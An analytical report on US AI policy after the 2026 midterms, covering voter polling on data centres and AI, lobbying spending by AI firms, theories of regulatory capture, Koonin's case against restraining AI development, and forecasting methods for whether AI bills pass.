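In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. The question covers every kind of harm, from lost jobs and cheating at school to human extinction, so it can't show how many voters had catastrophic risk in mind.

The figure that advocates quote most comes from another question in the poll. Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, report that 23 per cent of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and 33 per cent called them a "major" factor, a total of 56 per cent. Reports differ on what the question covered. Nazzaro and Frazin refer to data centres, Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) to AI data centres, and the law firm Crowell & Moring to AI and data centres. If pollsters asked only about data centres, the 56 per cent is almost no evidence of how much voters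 support safety plans or audits.

Other polls found that AI was a top concern for few voters. In an NBC poll in October, 3 per cent of voters named AI data centres as the most important issue. After the election, the Republican polling firm Cygnal found that AI had driven 1 per cent of votes, the lowest of all the options, according to Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*.

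These results can all be right, because the exit poll let people call any number of issues important, while the other two polls made them choose one. A voter who blamed a data centre for a higher electricity bill would count among the 56 per cent in the exit poll, but as a cost-of-living voter in the other two. Letting people choose many issues exaggerates how much each one matters, while letting them choose only one hides their other concerns. The economy ranked above AI in both kinds of poll.

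AI had still become more salient very quickly. After state elections in November 2025, *The under-the-radar factor that helped Democrats win* (Goldman, 2025) suggested only that data centres might be a "sleeper issue" the following year. By August 2026, Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) said public opinion had swung from cautiously optimistic to mostly negative over electricity rates, water and jobs. Campaigns and outside groups had spent more than $45 million since January on advertisements that mentioned data centres, according to an NPR analysis in MPR News' *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026). ynet reports that 659 Democratic election advertisements mentioned data centres in this campaign, up from none between 2020 and 2024.

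It is less clear whether the issue won votes. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, by academics who surveyed 1,000 adults in August, found that opponents of data centres were more likely to back Democrats for Congress, even after allowing for party, ideology and demographic differences. This correlation may exist because people who had already decided to vote Democratic adopted the party's new cause. Reason notes that Democrats who featured data centres prominently in their advertising tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. It attributes this to Republicans also turning against data centres, which left Democrats little to contrast themselves with. Another possible explanation is that Democrats in difficult districts were more likely to campaign on the issue.

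### The local votes on data centres

The clearest evidence of what people wanted comes from local ballots, where they voted on specific proposals instead of answering a pollster. Mills reports that opponents of data centre development won 40 of 41 such votes in November. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres, and rejected 13 that would have helped developers build. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposed review requirement for data centres and other projects. Counts vary slightly, and Bloomberg reports that 43 cities voted for restrictions.

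Such votes tend to happen where a project has already angered people, so 40 out of 41 overstates national opposition. But surveys also found majority opposition. In the academics' August survey, 65 per cent of respondents, and 52 per cent of Republicans, opposed a data centre in their own community. In NBC's exit poll, 76 per cent did.

Respondents also gave reasons in their own words. Twenty-eight per cent mentioned the environment, 15 per cent their quality of life, including noise, and 10 per cent utility bills. Thirteen per cent expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry, including one who wanted AI "proven safe" before large-scale deployment. People who fear catastrophe are at most part of that 13 per cent. However, the academics published only some of the answers, and people who mentioned noise may also worry about extinction, even if it wasn't the first thing that came to mind.

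Concern about AI overlaps with opposition to local data centres. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that people who expected AI to do more harm than good opposed a local data centre, while those who expected it to help were more open to one. Andrew Mamo, who advised several Democratic campaigns, told Mills's panel that voters "weren't really mad about any one very specific thing happening with AI" but felt that the world was slipping out of their control. If he is right, people may oppose data centres because they are the part of AI that a town can refuse.

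A town that refuses a data center does not make any model safer, because the developer can build in the next county and train the same model there. And a law that required audits and incident reports would not reduce the noise or lower electricity bills.

### What the election gives advocates of safety rules

If Culpepper is right about quiet and loud issues, the rise in salience should help anyone who wants to regulate AI. It should help less with frontier safety, because politicians can satisfy voters with other measures. A senator who backs a bill on data centres, for example, can tell voters she stood up to the AI industry without ever having voted on an audit. On 9 November, six days after the election, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to take up a bill on federal permits that would also protect households from the electricity costs of data centres. Crowell & Moring, which reports the vote,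 expects further data-centre bills in the new Congress.

The allies that supporters of AI regulation gained in Congress are easier to identify. The House will include Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, an author of Colorado's AI law, both of whom had help from Public First. William Lawrence, a Democrat from Michigan, built his campaign on opposition to local data centres and also called for a pause in AI development, so at least one candidate has connected voters' anger about data centres to AI itself. Lau and colleagues report that more than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write bills and to respond when AI systems malfunction.

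The Democrats' 56 Senate seats still leave them four short of the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster. Jesse Hunt, the spokesman for Leading the Future, also pointed to the 60-vote threshold after the election. His network can lose most of its close races and still benefit if Congress passes nothing, but it needs Congress to act to get the federal law it wants, which would override state laws.

The state election results made that second aim more urgent for the industry. Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments. They also won the attorney general's office in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. Many of their candidates had promised to deal with data centres and digital surveillance, while fewer had made promises about frontier models. But a state government that wants to regulate those models can now copy legislation from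 California, New York and Illinois.

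## What AI companies spend on lobbying and what it achieves

AI companies lobby every year, whether or not there is an election. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), a watchdog group's review of federal filings, found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia had spent about $37 million on federal lobbying since the start of 2024. By Bloomberg's count, the two AI campaign networks spent roughly three times as much on the midterms alone. But lobbyists can get a clause rewritten, which a super PAC can't do.

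### Seven companies since 2023

The table shows federal lobbying spending in millions of dollars per quarter, except where it gives a figure for a whole year. The older figures come mainly from Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023) and *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). The figures for April to June 2026 come from The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026). For July to September 2026, Meta's figure comes from Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026), and the other three come from Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026).

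| | July–September 2023 | July–September 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 5.1 | 5.8 | 5.9 (July–September) |
| Amazon | 4.3 | 4.4 | 4.4 (April–June) |
| Google | 3.0 | 3.6 | 3.6 (April–June) |
| Microsoft | 2.3 | 2.0 | 2.7 (April–June) |
| Nvidia | 0.6 in all of 2024 | 1.9 | 2.2 (July–September) |
| Anthropic | At least 0.05 | Just over 1 | 2.1 (July–September) |
| OpenAI | 0.4 in all of 2023 | Under 1 | 1.5 (July–September) |

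Meta's quarterly spending rose by only about a sixth in three years, while the frontier developers that had barely lobbied in 2023 began to catch up with much older companies. In 2025, Meta spent $26.3 million, Amazon $17.9 million and Google's parent, Alphabet, $13.1 million, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026). Anthropic spent $3.1 million that year, according to Quartz (2026), and more than that in the first half of 2026.

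More than 500 organisations lobbied the federal government on AI in the first half of 2025. That was about as many as a year earlier and almost twice as many as in 2023, according to a Financial Times count reported in PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC* (2025). Many organisations that lobby on AI have little stake in frontier safety. Those that listed AI in their 2023 filings included Coca-Cola, several sports leagues and AARP, a group for older Americans that was concerned about age discrimination by hiring software.

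### What a filing shows

Under the federal Lobbying Disclosure Act, a company reports each quarter a single total for its lobbying, the subjects and bills it lobbied on, and the chambers and agencies it contacted. It doesn't have to divide the total by subject, name the officials its lobbyists met or state whether it wanted a bill to pass. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* reports that lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025. These limits on disclosure make that figure hard to interpret, and it probably includes contracts in which AI was one subject among several.

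Anthropic's filing for the third quarter of 2026 reports $2.1 million of lobbying on chip exports, children's online safety, President Trump's order renaming AI and a bill to make data-centre companies pay for the electricity costs they cause. It does not break the total down by issue. OpenAI listed safety oversight, cybersecurity tests of frontier models, copyright and antitrust protection for sharing information, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026). Antitrust protection could let developers warn each other about dangers, and perhaps agree to slow down together, as several chief executives proposed in September. It could also help them act jointly against smaller rivals, and OpenAI's filing does not distinguish between these uses.

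Even the totals can be unreliable. POGO put the three companies' spending for that quarter at $7.5 million, but their own filings add up to $5.8 million. Infobae attributes the gap to different accounting methods. POGO may also have counted some spending twice, because a company's total normally includes its payments to outside lobbying firms, which file their own reports.

Federal lobbying filings mostly leave out lobbying of state governments, advertising and grants to think tanks. But a company may report under the tax code's definition of lobbying, which includes some state lobbying and appeals to the public. Nvidia does this, while OpenAI and Anthropic use the narrower definition in the lobbying law, so Nvidia's figures aren't strictly comparable with theirs.

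Issue One, a group that campaigns against money in politics, counted 324 lobbyists working for six large technology companies in the second quarter, 111 of them for Alphabet (*Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day*, 2026). The same analysis notes that the Trump administration appointed Mark Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and the investor Marc Andreessen to a White House advisory council on AI. A seat on that council costs a company almost nothing and may be worth more than several lobbyists, but its value doesn't appear in lobbying filings.

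### Who pays for the safety groups

A few rich donors provide much of the money for AI safety groups. The largest is probably Coefficient Giving, known until late 2025 as Open Philanthropy, which mainly distributes the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2021, Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency that the institute valued at about $665 million. Anthropic supplied half of Public First's money.

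Most of the philanthropic money pays for research, training and grants. US tax law limits how much a charity can spend on lobbying. Charities that choose the spending test can spend at most $1 million a year, less than half of what Anthropic spent between July and September 2026. Some charities, including the Center for AI Safety, therefore set up a separate "action fund", which has no such cap, but donations to it aren't tax-deductible. The Center for AI Safety's action fund sponsored SB 1047.

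Some of the money spent on AI politics supports regulation. Public First outspent the industry's network in the midterms, and Anthropic, which spent almost as much as Nvidia on lobbying in the third quarter, has supported several safety laws. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the safety group Alliance for Secure AI Action, therefore overstated the imbalance when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". His claim is closer to the truth for lobbying by older companies, since Meta alone spends nearly $6 million a quarter and has opposed most of the binding rules described so far.

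The safety groups' funding also creates a conflict of interest. Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, were both early investors in Anthropic. A donor with a stake in the company could profit from a rule that hurt its rivals more than it hurt Anthropic. However, the institute wants a ban on superintelligence, which would cost Anthropic a great deal, so this conflict explains little of what the institute asks for.

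### Seventeen experts on how companies influence policy

Much of the influence on policy leaves no record, so some researchers have interviewed people who see it happen. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, reports 17 interviews with AI policy experts, conducted in January and February 2024. The experts reviewed a list of ways companies can influence policy, added any that were missing and picked out those that mattered most in AI.

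| Channel | Interviews that identified it | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies steer which problems and solutions officials consider |
| Advocacy | 13 | Companies take part directly in making policy, for example by meeting legislators |
| Academic capture | 10 | Companies influence the researchers on whom officials rely |
| Information management | 9 | Companies control what officials learn about the technology |
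| Status | 7 | Officials defer to prestigious companies and people |
| Media capture | 7 | Companies influence what the press reports |

Lobbying filings are likely to show only advocacy. If the experts are right, the filings miss the most important channel of influence, since a company that has persuaded officials to see AI mainly as a race with China may not need to lobby against an audit bill.

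The interviews can't show how well any of these channels work, because the experts named channels they had noticed companies trying or had read about. The researchers found people through lists, searches and personal referrals, and contacted nobody who worked for a company developing general-purpose models. Only two of the interviews were with current or former congressional staff. Showing interviewees a list of channels probably raised the counts, because recognising a channel is easier than thinking of one. The interviews took place before the fight over SB 1047, the AI super PACs and the second Trump administration, so a repeat of the study might rank the channels differently.

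Most of the experts didn't think companies had already captured American AI policy. They worried more that industry influence would produce weak rules, or none, than that large companies would use strict rules to keep out competitors.

### Who supplies evidence to regulators

Federal agencies must usually publish a draft of a new rule and consider public comments on it. They also invite comments when they are only gathering information. If companies use their technical knowledge to overwhelm regulators, it should be visible in these comments, among other places.

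*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines comments on 40 proposals and requests for information about AI from ten federal agencies. The researchers began with 13,698 comments and removed very short attachments, copies from mass campaigns and files that a program couldn't read, which left 2,664. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited. When they checked its output against comments they had labelled by hand, roughly four in five of the citations it found were correct.

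Businesses cited less evidence than most other groups. For comments of equal length, universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which cited websites most often. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses, which suggests that businesses leave the legal argument to the associations they fund.

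Tran and colleagues also expected businesses to cite their own work more often than other groups did, as earlier research on public health had found, but they saw no reliable difference. More than half of the self-citations came from 38 organisations, and 13 of them were civil society groups.

The study therefore gives little support to the idea that companies win over regulators by citing large amounts of research in public comments, but it leaves open whether they do so in other ways. A developer may give an agency information nobody else has by describing its own unpublished tests, without citing anything. Companies can also make their case in private meetings, while a university researcher may only be able to submit a comment. The researchers suspect that some companies call for "evidence-based" policy to delay rules, since those companies supply so little evidence themselves. That is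 possible, but the number of citations in a comment doesn't show a company's motive.

The study also does not measure whether agencies changed anything in response. Tran and colleagues cite research on 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, which found that about two-thirds of the comments agencies cited led to no change in the binding text. Agencies often mention a comment only to show a court that they considered it.

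### Does the side with more money win?

The most thorough study of what lobbying changes in Washington is *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009) by Frank Baumgartner, Jeffrey Berry and colleagues. They chose lobbyists at random from disclosure reports and asked each about the issue they had worked on most recently. They then followed the resulting 98 issues from 1999 to 2002, using more than 300 interviews.

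*Lobbying and Policy Change*, a 2009 study of 98 US federal policy issues, found only a weak link between resources and results. The side that spent more on lobbying won about half the time, and so did the side that gave more in campaign contributions. Allies in senior government posts helped much more. Defenders of existing policy had the strongest advantage, since nothing had changed after four years on about six in ten of the issues.

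Money had so little effect partly because both sides usually had some. Rich and poor organisations often worked together, much as the owner of xAI and a youth group both supported SB 1047. The advantage of defending existing policy may also come partly from money, because wealthy groups may have won those policies long before the study began. AI is too new for this to apply. Developers benefit from existing policy mainly because there were almost no laws on frontier models to begin with. When they want a new law, such as federal preemption, their opponents have the advantage.

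Lobbying can be worth the money for a company even if it rarely changes the outcome. Suppose a bill would cost a developer $1 billion, and $2 million of lobbying reduces the bill's chance of passing by half a percentage point. The lobbying saves the company $5 million on average, more than twice what it spent, but a researcher who studied only a few dozen bills would probably detect no effect. The economist Karam Kang (2016) found this pattern in American energy policy. Lobbying changed a provision's chance of becoming law very slightly, but the average return was more than 130 per cent.

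Lobbying also has effects that a count of wins and losses misses. In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006), Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff argue that lobbyists mostly help legislators who already agree with them, by supplying research, draft amendments and counts of likely votes. A congressional office has few staff and hundreds of subjects to cover, so this help lets a friendly member do more on a company's behalf. This would fit Baumgartner's results, in which allies were important. It also means that a well-informed safety group can achieve a good deal with little money if it finds a legislator who wants its drafts.

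### Bills that nobody introduces

Baumgartner and his colleagues could study only issues on which somebody was already lobbying. A legislator might abandon a proposal before writing it down, because of the threat of a super PAC or for other reasons, and that proposal would have no bill number, hearing or vote. According to POGO, members of the current Congress have introduced at least 99 bills on AI, but a company that was very good at keeping other bills from being introduced would appear to have lobbied against few bills and defeated few.

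Researchers can compare places to look for corporate influence that doesn't depend on lobbying. In *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), the political scientist Matthew Crenson compared two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana. East Chicago, which had several large companies, adopted an air pollution law in 1949. Gary, which U.S. Steel had built and still dominated, did not adopt one until 1962. U.S. Steel had taken little open part in the debate, but Crenson concluded that its reputation for power had kept the issue off the agenda without any need for lobbying.

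A similar study of AI could compare states where developers employ many people or plan large data centres with otherwise similar states where they don't. California would complicate the comparison because it has the most to lose from driving AI companies away, yet its legislators introduced the first major frontier safety bill. They may know more about AI than legislators elsewhere, or California's market may be too important for companies to leave. The study would therefore need to include many states.

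### Three accounts of regulatory capture

People who accuse AI companies of capturing regulation often mean opposite things. Some investors, open-source developers and free-market groups think safety rules protect large developers from competition. Others think companies talk about safety to avoid binding rules. A third group, including most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed, worries most that companies weaken the rules governments propose.

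The best evidence that developers want rules as a barrier to competitors is Sam Altman's testimony to the Senate in May 2023 that the government should license the most capable models. Stigler would expect an established firm to seek such a rule. But the next year OpenAI, like Google and Meta, opposed SB 1047, although the bill was milder than licensing. In March 2025 OpenAI proposed relief from regulation in return for working with the government, according to Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026).

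The size threshold in SB 53 weakens the charge further because it exempts most newcomers. The law may still favour the largest companies over those that have just crossed the threshold. If compliance cost every covered developer $5 million a year, that would be 1 per cent of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue and 0.01 per cent for one with $50 billion. The $5 million figure is hypothetical and probably high for a law that mostly requires published plans and reports.

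Rules on how AI is used can burden small companies more than rules on the models themselves. In 2021 the European Commission estimated that bringing a typical high-risk system worth about €170,000 into line with its proposed AI Act would cost €6,000 to €7,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for checks. The total is 5 to 9 per cent of the system's value, and small firms would have to pay it too. CalChamber and OpenAI both preferred rules on uses to duties on models, so the worry about small firms is a better argument against their approach than against frontier safety laws. Their preference isn't evidence of a plan to crush competitors, though, because many of those small firms buy from the large developers.

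The charge of regulatory capture would be strongest against a ban on releasing open models, which would remove a cheap competitor to OpenAI and Anthropic whatever its effect on safety. Whether developers may publish their models' parameters was among the main subjects of AI lobbying in mid-2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026). An analyst could test for capture by comparing each company's position on open release with how it sells its own models.

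Some evidence supports the claim that companies talk about safety to avoid regulation. The White House accord of September 2026 is unenforceable, and OpenAI asked for lighter obligations in Brussels while publicly calling for regulation. But the claim fits Anthropic poorly, since the company supported SB 53 and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked for mandatory testing. Talking about safety is also a risky way to avoid regulation, because legislators can write what companies say into law, as they did in SB 53.

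The record best supports the view that companies weaken rules. Wiener and Hochul removed many of the provisions the industry disliked, though both laws passed and Congress rejected preemption. Some of the companies' objections also improved the text, as when CalChamber pointed out a catch-22 in SB 1047.

Weakening a rule counts as capture only if the result goes against the public interest. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed named 14 goals for AI regulation, including preventing harm, innovation and privacy. Even if two people agree about what the lobbyists did, one who cares mainly about preventing harm may see the removal of audits from SB 53 as capture, while one who cares mainly about innovation may see it as an improvement.

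## How analysts judge what can pass

When Scott Wiener took audits out of SB 53, he gave up some protection for a better chance that the governor would sign it. Whether that was a good trade depends on how likely the stronger bill was to become law and how much the audits would have achieved. Legislators and campaigners mostly guess at both. Analysts have tried to do better by reasoning from the nature of the technology, by scoring proposals or surveying experts, and by forecasting.

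### Adopted, kept, enforced and effective

Someone who calls a measure infeasible may mean that no legislature will adopt it, that a later government will undo it, that nobody will enforce it, or that it would do little good even if every developer obeyed. SB 1047 was never adopted. President Biden's 2023 order on AI needed no vote in Congress, but his successor revoked it less than 15 months later. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act is still law, yet there is no public sign of the national exercise it requires.

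A rule can also survive and be enforced without reducing the danger. *GPS-Bench* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026), a preprint on automating policy analysis, gives the example of a law that makes domestic cloud companies report large training runs. A developer can keep a run hidden from officials by renting computers abroad. Higher fines wouldn't help, because they would apply only to companies the law already covers. Incident reports have a similar weakness if the authority that receives them can't order a developer to stop.

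A measure has to succeed in all four respects, so the chances multiply. If it has a 70 per cent chance in each, its overall chance is 24 per cent.

### Koonin's case against restraining development

Steven Koonin, a physicist and former under secretary at the US Department of Energy, doubts that any regulation, however well drafted, can restrain the development of more capable AI models, which goes on in many countries at once. In *Regulating AI Development*, a June working paper for the Hoover Institution, he accepts that governments can regulate how people use AI, for instance in hiring or medicine (Koonin, 2026).

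Koonin's first reason is verification. Inspectors can police nuclear weapons, if imperfectly, because making them takes large plants and rare materials that satellites and sensors can detect. A biological weapon takes much less, but DNA suppliers can flag dangerous sequences, and a government that vaccinated its own people before an attack might give itself away. He thinks inspectors have no comparable signs to look for with AI. The chips are on general sale, researchers publish the methods, and anyone can copy a finished model in seconds. From outside, he writes, training a 70-billion-parameter model on rented computers looks the same as forecasting the weather. AI is also weakening the checks on biological weapons, because it can help people design dangerous sequences that screening databases don't contain.

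Even if inspectors could verify compliance with an agreement, Koonin expects countries to break it once complying became expensive. He compares it to climate policy, where governments have repeatedly missed or revised their targets because the costs are immediate and the benefits are distant and shared with other countries. A country that held back on AI while its rival did not would also give up military power as well as income. Because authoritarian governments could cheat in secret while democracies complied in public view, the agreement would mainly restrain democracies, the countries that worry Koonin least.

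Koonin also thinks the benefits of AI would weaken any government's resolve to restrain it. Most citizens wouldn't notice a loss if their country gave up nuclear weapons, but restraining AI could deprive them of better diagnoses, new drugs and higher harvests. Doctors, farmers and teachers would therefore join software companies in opposing restraint. He doesn't think public hostility to AI changes this, since most of it concerns energy use and how companies apply AI rather than whether America should build better models.

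For these reasons he rejects compulsory safety tests before release. He sees more merit in a proposal to supervise developers the way examiners supervise banks. But he points out that a developer could escape supervision by moving abroad or publishing its model, while a bank can't escape because it needs a charter, deposit insurance and access to the central bank.

Koonin would require developers working in the United States to keep detailed records of their models' abilities, safety tests and incidents, and to share them confidentially with a government body. He would invest in defending infrastructure against AI-enabled attacks and in research into what models have learned (interpretability). He wants America to stay at the frontier. He would limit international agreements to narrow subjects, such as AI designed to make biological weapons or to attack nuclear command systems. He cites the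 Chemical Weapons Convention and DNA screening as precedents, and concedes that they can work in part.

This agenda is stricter than it sounds, because Koonin sees value in a supervisor that can require precautions before a problem becomes a public crisis. California's SB 53 gives no official that power.

### Replies to Koonin

Koonin's example of a hidden training run is fairly small. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text. A 70-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens would therefore need about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, roughly a sixteenth of the 10^26 threshold in the Californian and New York laws. A run of 10^26 operations would keep 30,000 of the leading chips of 2023 busy for about three months. Koonin writes that such a data centre differs from an ordinary one only in degree, but an inspector can measure that difference.

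Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that governments can detect this hardware, count it and deny it to particular buyers, partly because very few companies make it. Yonadav Shavit (2023), in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes that chips save occasional snapshots of the model they are training, which inspectors could later compare with the developer's records. This is still only a proposal, and it would become less useful over time because developers keep finding ways to reach a given level of ability with less computing. It would also miss anyone who steals a model instead of training one. Monitoring could probably slow the spread of the most capable models for some years, which is less than a permanent ban requires but more than Koonin allows.

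Developers are also less free to leave than Koonin suggests, since they need American chips, staff and customers. Export controls made Anthropic withdraw two models worldwide in the month his paper appeared. His argument is stronger for foreign developers, whom an American supervisor can't reach.

Countries have restrained some dangerous technologies for a long time. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. By 2023, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared, more than 70,000 tonnes. Koonin could answer that nuclear programmes are hard to hide and that armies had found chemical weapons of limited use, while AI is useful to almost everyone. That is a good answer for AI as it is now. But his rule is that countries do what serves them, and their view of what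 serves them could change. A government that came to believe superintelligence would escape everyone's control, including its own, would want a ban out of self-interest.

The argument about benefits is strongest against a long halt, because an audit harms a cancer patient only if it delays a model that would have helped her. Koonin also assumes that doctors and farmers would organise to protect benefits that each of them shares with millions of other people. Olson's theory gives reason to doubt that they would, and developers are more likely to campaign in their name.

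Political limits can also change faster than technical ones. Koonin wrote before the attack on Hugging Face. By September, senators were discussing whether the government should be able to block releases, though they had not agreed on a bill by early December.

### Scoring proposals and asking experts

Koonin's method can rule measures out, but it can't rank two bills that both fall within his limits. Scoring systems are meant to allow such comparisons. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) describes software that scores how strongly a policy's text emphasises five goals: safety, national security, civil rights, competition and industrial policy. Each score combines weighted items. In the safety score, for example, provisions on testing count for 25 per cent and whistleblower protections for 10 per cent. The researchers developed the scoring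 with 91 model policies and interviews with 24 experts, and tried it on 883 other documents.

The software can show a legislator that a bill presented as consumer protection is mostly about exports. Carvão and colleagues state explicitly that it does not estimate whether a bill will pass or work. Some of their experts warned that a law's effects depend on money and enforcement, which the text alone may not reveal. For example, SB 53's public computing cluster could earn points for industrial policy even though the legislature has not yet funded it.

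*Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) scores policies on how much they would reduce harm, experts' estimates of their cost, public opinion and political viability. A search program then looks for sets of policies that balance all of these well. These sets are starting points, and a policymaker would still need to find out whether legislators would vote for them.

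A simpler method is to ask experts directly. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 29 European specialists in mid-2024 about how likely and how desirable various developments were. Of the 203 people invited, 22 answered the first round and 19 the second. No more than two respondents in either round worked in industry.

| Development | Desirable or very desirable | Likely or very likely |
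|---|---|---|
| Strong global AI rules or bodies by the end of the decade | 86% | 28% |
| Severe limits on larger and more capable models, for safety, within a few years | 48% | 9% |
| AI moving too fast for governments to keep up over ten years | 0% | 81% |

The specialists wanted global rules much more than they expected them. Asked what would keep the EU's rules useful as AI changed, 84 per cent rated money and staff for enforcement as important, while 61 per cent said the same of a definition of AI that isn't tied to one technology. With so few respondents, one person's answer moves a result by about five percentage points. Answers such as "unlikely" are also harder to check precisely against events than a forecast of 20 per cent.

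In a pilot model, Le and colleagues had language models play politicians, voters, companies and security agencies, each with its own interests, and estimate the chance that a government would adopt a measure. They multiplied that chance by a rating of how well the measure would work, which they set by hand at 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2.

| Measure | Simulated chance of adoption | Rated effectiveness | Product |
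|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on AI voices in unsolicited calls | 0.82 | 0.8 | 0.66 |
| Disclosure of deepfakes in election advertising | 0.72 | 0.8 | 0.58 |
| Audits of AI for discrimination | 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.28 |
| Voluntary company commitments | 0.85 | 0.2 | 0.17 |
| Licence for frontier models | 0.08 | 0.8 | 0.06 |

When the simulation included a recent attack on the power grid, the licence's chance of adoption rose from 0.08 to 0.82. The licence's product would then be 0.66, level with that of the ban on AI voices. Le and colleagues caution that these are scenarios and not predictions. The model was right on 77 per cent of 48 real decisions from 2023 to 2025, described without hints about the outcome, but on only 66 per cent of the hard cases. It may also have memorised the outcomes of some famous bills.

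The ranking has a larger flaw for anyone worried about catastrophe. The effectiveness rating measures whether a rule would achieve its aim, not how much harm it would prevent, so a ban that stops fraudulent phone calls scores as high as a licence that might prevent mass deaths.

### Base rates and betting markets

Forecasters usually begin with a base rate, the share of similar measures that have passed. About 12 per cent of the state AI bills introduced in 2025 became law, judging by CCIA figures reported by Broadband Breakfast. The federal rate is much lower, at 2.5 per cent, or 14 of the 558 AI bills that Le and colleagues count since 2015.

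Neither figure measures a serious bill's chance of passing. Many bills are gestures or copies of other bills, which lowers the pass rate, while minor laws raise it. The federal figure probably also misses bills that Congress copied into a defence bill, because the originals did not pass separately. The passage of a state law on deepfakes is weak evidence about whether an audit law for frontier developers could pass.

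Even so, crude facts about a bill can predict its passage well. Le and colleagues scored forecasts by averaging the share of adopted measures and the share of failed ones that each method predicted correctly, so random guessing would score 0.5. A rule based only on jurisdiction scored 0.86, higher than the 0.80 of a language model given the bill's text. The model reached 0.89 when it also had a dated list of the events that led up to the bill.

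SB 1047 shows how far a forecaster may have to depart from a base rate. A forum discussion, *Why do people think there's a ~50% chance that Newsom will veto*, compared the governor's 15 per cent base rate for vetoes with market odds of about 50 per cent. Nine days before the decision, traders on Manifold's play-money market *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047* put the chance of a veto at 75 per cent. Newsom vetoed the bill, so the traders were much closer than the base rate. Metaculus' *Will California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) appears to have done better still, with a final forecast of 1 per cent for enactment, but the question closed the day after the veto, so that forecast may reflect the known result.

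Traders did less well on New York. In June 2025 Manifold users gave an AI safety bill there a 24 per cent chance of becoming law that year, but Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December. The forecast may still have been sound, because events with a 24 per cent chance should happen about one time in four. Judging forecasters' accuracy takes dozens of resolved questions, and there are still very few on frontier AI laws.

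Predicting that Congress will do nothing has been safer. The final crowd forecast on RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates* was a 1 per cent chance of a binding AI law before 2026, and none passed. The Pentagon's AI Futures Steering Committee, which Congress created in December 2025, did not count because the question excluded study committees.

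Forecasts for 2026 varied, largely because the questions did:

- Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026* showed 32 per cent in March for a law restricting products that use language models, including limits on particular uses.
- Manifold's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* showed 26 per cent in May. An executive order would count if it placed a new safety requirement on a company.
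- On Polymarket, where people bet real money, a federal AI safety bill stood at 13 per cent in late May, according to Miller (2026), in *Understanding the Low Odds of a Federal AI Safety Bill by 2027*.

The 32 per cent is a poor estimate of the chance of an audit law. Manifold's *What AI regulations will the US Congress pass into law* allows a fairer comparison because it listed several measures together. In October 2025 its users put the chance of passage by January 2027 at 43 per cent for limits on deepfakes of real people, 23 per cent for more liability for AI harms, and 13 per cent for restrictions on models above a certain size.

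Prediction markets with few traders deserve little trust. Manifold's *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027* stood at 38 per cent in November 2025, with six traders. By March 2026 it had 13 traders and had fallen to 24 per cent. The fall is consistent with the defeat of preemption in the defence bill, but one or two new traders could have caused it.

### A worked estimate for two measures

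Prediction markets rarely cover the exact measure an analyst cares about, so analysts may have to make their own estimates. The example below compares a federal law requiring yearly outside audits of frontier developers, which Congress would have to pass by 3 January 2029, with a provision in a single year's defence bill that orders a study of AI emergencies. The inputs are illustrative, and each is the chance that a step succeeds if every earlier step has succeeded.

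| | Audit law | Study in a defence bill |
|---|---|---|
| A committee approves it | 50% | 80% |
| The House passes the bill | 70% | 98% |
| The bill gets 60 Senate votes | 25% | 98% |
| Negotiators keep it in the final text | 100% | 80% |
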